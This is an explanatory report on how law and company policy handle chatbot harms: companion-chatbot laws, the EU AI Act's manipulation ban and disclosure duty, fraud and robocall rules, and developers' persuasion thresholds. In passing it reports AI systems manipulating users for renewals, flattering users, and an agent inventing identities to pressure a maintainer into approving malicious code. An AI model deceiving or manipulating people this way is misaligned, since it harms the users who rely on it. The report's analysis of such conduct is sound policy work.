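Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the allegations resemble those in earlier suits against Meta over social media, which Meta settled in August.

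### Laws on companion chatbots

Some governments have set rules for companion chatbots in advance, because lawsuits come only after an injury. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start that they are not talking to a person, and again at least every three hours in a long conversation. Operators must also have a way to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

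California's law followed in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and publish their procedures for handling talk of suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

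In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that Gemini had helped her plan her suicide, which she did not attempt. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that one of their claims is under the companion-chatbot law. The girl first came across Gemini in a Google search, so the case may test whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion. The law's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, and many people use ordinary chatbots that way.

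Both laws seem better suited to a crisis than to a gradual change. Reminders that the chatbot is an AI correct a mistake that few attached users make, since people can grow fond of a chatbot while knowing what it is. Referral to a crisis service is more useful, but it depends on someone expressing suicidal thoughts. Neither law does much for people who slowly lose contact with others, such as a widower who has stopped calling his brother.

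China has gone further with its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited companies from designing such services to replace social contact or make users dependent. Companies would have to watch for signs of excessive dependence, remind users to pause after two hours and have a person take over when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. They also could not obstruct someone who wanted to leave, which would rule out many of the replies that companion apps give when a user says goodbye. The drawback is that companies must closely monitor users' emotions to detect dependence, which means collecting very sensitive information about them.

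### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that manipulates people in a particular way. The wellness subscription described earlier can illustrate the provision's parts. Its chatbot learned to encourage a woman's distrust of her surgery because distrustful customers renewed more often.

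The system must first use a subliminal technique or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one. Hints that misrepresent the surgery could be deceptive. The company might object that nobody wrote them on purpose, but the European Commission's guidelines answer much of this objection. They cover techniques that objectively aim to undermine a person's free choice, and recognise that a system may learn these in training.

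The technique must then have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, regulators don't have to settle whether a machine has intentions. The technique must also lead her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. This part is satisfied if she stopped her diuretic because of the messages, but not if she had already decided to stop.

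Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm to her or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. Untreated heart failure would surely qualify. The Act's introductory text says the harm may accumulate over time, so a month of small hints could count together. It also says the harm need not be intentional, but that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. As in paragraph (a), the system must have the objective or effect of distorting behaviour, and there must be significant harm. A chatbot that pressed a confused 85-year-old to buy useless insurance could break this rule even if everything it said was true. The Commission's guidelines don't count loneliness as a "specific" situation because anyone may experience it,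 although exploiting it could still fall under paragraph (a).

A company that breaks either ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But because the bans require significant harm, much manipulation remains lawful under the Act, such as an AI companion promising "one more thing" to a user who is leaving, which takes up about a minute of her time. Older consumer law may cover some of these tactics, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling whether or not it causes significant harm.

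Akbulut and colleagues, the mostly Google DeepMind team that ran the experiments with a hidden goal, argue that process harm should also count. Regulators could then act on transcripts before anyone was hurt, whereas Article 5 requires them to show that injury is likely.

Process harm would be a weak basis for fines, though. The language model that counted manipulative techniques in those experiments was unreliable on difficult examples, and a company could hardly know in advance whether a sympathetic reply would count as manipulative. It makes more sense to require developers to measure process harm and publish the results. Regulators could then look for injuries where the rate is high.

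### The duty to say that a chatbot is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes a separate duty that does not depend on harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

This duty to disclose addresses the problem of chatbots passing for people, as in the romance scam experiment. Honest companies will now have to prevent that, but scam compounds won't comply. Disclosure also does little against the other harms. For example, sycophantic replies shifted people's judgement just as much when people knew that an AI had written them.

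### Fraud, impersonation and robocalls

Existing criminal law covers fraudsters who use chatbots. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue, with the intention of making a gain or causing someone a loss. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

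The supplement seller who gives his chatbot a nurse's name plainly meets this test. It doesn't matter whether a customer believes the chatbot or buys anything, because the offence lies in the dishonest representation. He might claim that he only told the chatbot to sell capsules and that it made up the medical claims. The words "might be" then matter, because if he has read some of the conversations and carries on, he knows that what the chatbot tells people might be untrue. If he has never read any, the case is harder to prove, because carelessness alone isn't dishonesty.

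The United States has added rules that are easier to enforce than criminal law. Since April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has banned posing as a business or a government body. The rule lets the FTC seek financial penalties and refunds for victims. The FTC proposed extending it to cover posing as an individual but does not appear to have done so. A scam call that uses a grandson's cloned voice is therefore probably outside the rule, although it is still a crime.

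A 1991 US law requires consent before a phone call that uses an artificial or recorded voice, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People who receive such calls without consenting can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The total penalty therefore grows with the number of people a caller reaches, which is what low-cost AI conversation increases most.

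The ruling came weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant responsible, $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025, so the regulatory penalty was easier to impose than the criminal one. Neither penalty is much use against most scammers, who are unknown or abroad.

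### Developers' own thresholds

Some developers set capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards, but they disagree about whether to set one for persuasion. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached this level.

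The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so it is aimed at people who would use a model to manipulate others. It fits less well when a chatbot learns to manipulate its own users because it is trained to get their approval. The threshold of harm on a "severe scale" is also so high that a model could push thousands of people into bad financial decisions without reaching it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a medium risk. The revised version of April 2025 dropped the category. OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with persuasion through its rules on political use and by investigating misuse. The revised framework tracks only risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in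 damage, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Those criteria exclude gradual harm almost by definition. OpenAI has a point that persuasion does not resemble a biological weapon, and that withholding a model would do little about persuasion if small open models can be trained to persuade nearly as well. But OpenAI removed the category before the strongest evidence appeared, which is that newer models have out-persuaded champion debaters. It doesn't seem to have restored the category, though it said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models.

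European rules partly override this choice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies signed in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. It focuses on manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions. OpenAI therefore still has to assess the risk in Europe, but outsiders may see much less of the results than if the company published them with each new model.

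### Harms that fall between the rules

Slow dependence is the clearest gap in the rules described here, and only China's rules aim directly at dependence. CNA reports that Character.AI's active users spend an average of two hours a day talking to its chatbots. If a user gradually loses touch with his friends, he has no false statement to complain about and no diagnosable injury. Article 5 might apply if the app had used manipulative techniques, but a chatbot's warmth and good memory are not obviously manipulative.

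Existing law also may not cover deception by an AI agent when no human intended to deceive. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent invented identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Fraud requires a dishonest person, and no person was dishonest here. Article 5 of the EU AI Act concerns systems that distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but the maintainer refused to approve the code. If he had approved it and lost money, he could have argued negligence against whoever ran the agent. The reasoning in *Moffatt* would help him, because a company that is liable for what its chatbot says should presumably be liable for what its agent says too. But he would first have to find out who ran the agent. A rule requiring agents to identify their operator when they contact strangers would address this problem more directly than a new definition of fraud.

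One-sided persuasion with true facts also escapes, mostly on purpose. A law against selective advocacy would catch nearly every election leaflet.

### The case against further rules

General law has adapted well so far. The tribunal in *Moffatt* decided the case without a statute about AI, and fraud law applies whether a person or an AI writes the message. New rules take years to write, and the products they describe may no longer exist when the rules take effect. The evidence for some of the harms is also weak. For example, using a warm chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on average wellbeing, so a rule against warmth would deprive many people of something they enjoy to protect a minority that nobody can yet identify.

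Some popular remedies don't work well either. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce a shopping chatbot's influence, and cards about AI's risks made people trust it less without making them more confident about when to rely on it. Because notices are cheap, legislators may require them and then regard the problem as solved.

Liability can also cause harm. A company that fears being sued over a suicide may train its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions suicide, though some users credit these conversations with keeping them alive. Character.AI partly blames legal expenses for its bankruptcy, but it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month and spending heavily on computing power and staff. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the platform, which has more than 20 million monthly users, will close if no suitable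 buyer appears. Many of those users would then suddenly lose a companion, which is one of the harms the rules are meant to prevent.

These arguments are stronger against bans and mandatory designs than against duties to keep and share records. Companies hold most of the evidence about who is harmed, and they currently choose what to publish. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. These reports will let outsiders compare companies for the first time, but they won't show whether the referrals helped or how many people needed one and didn't get it.
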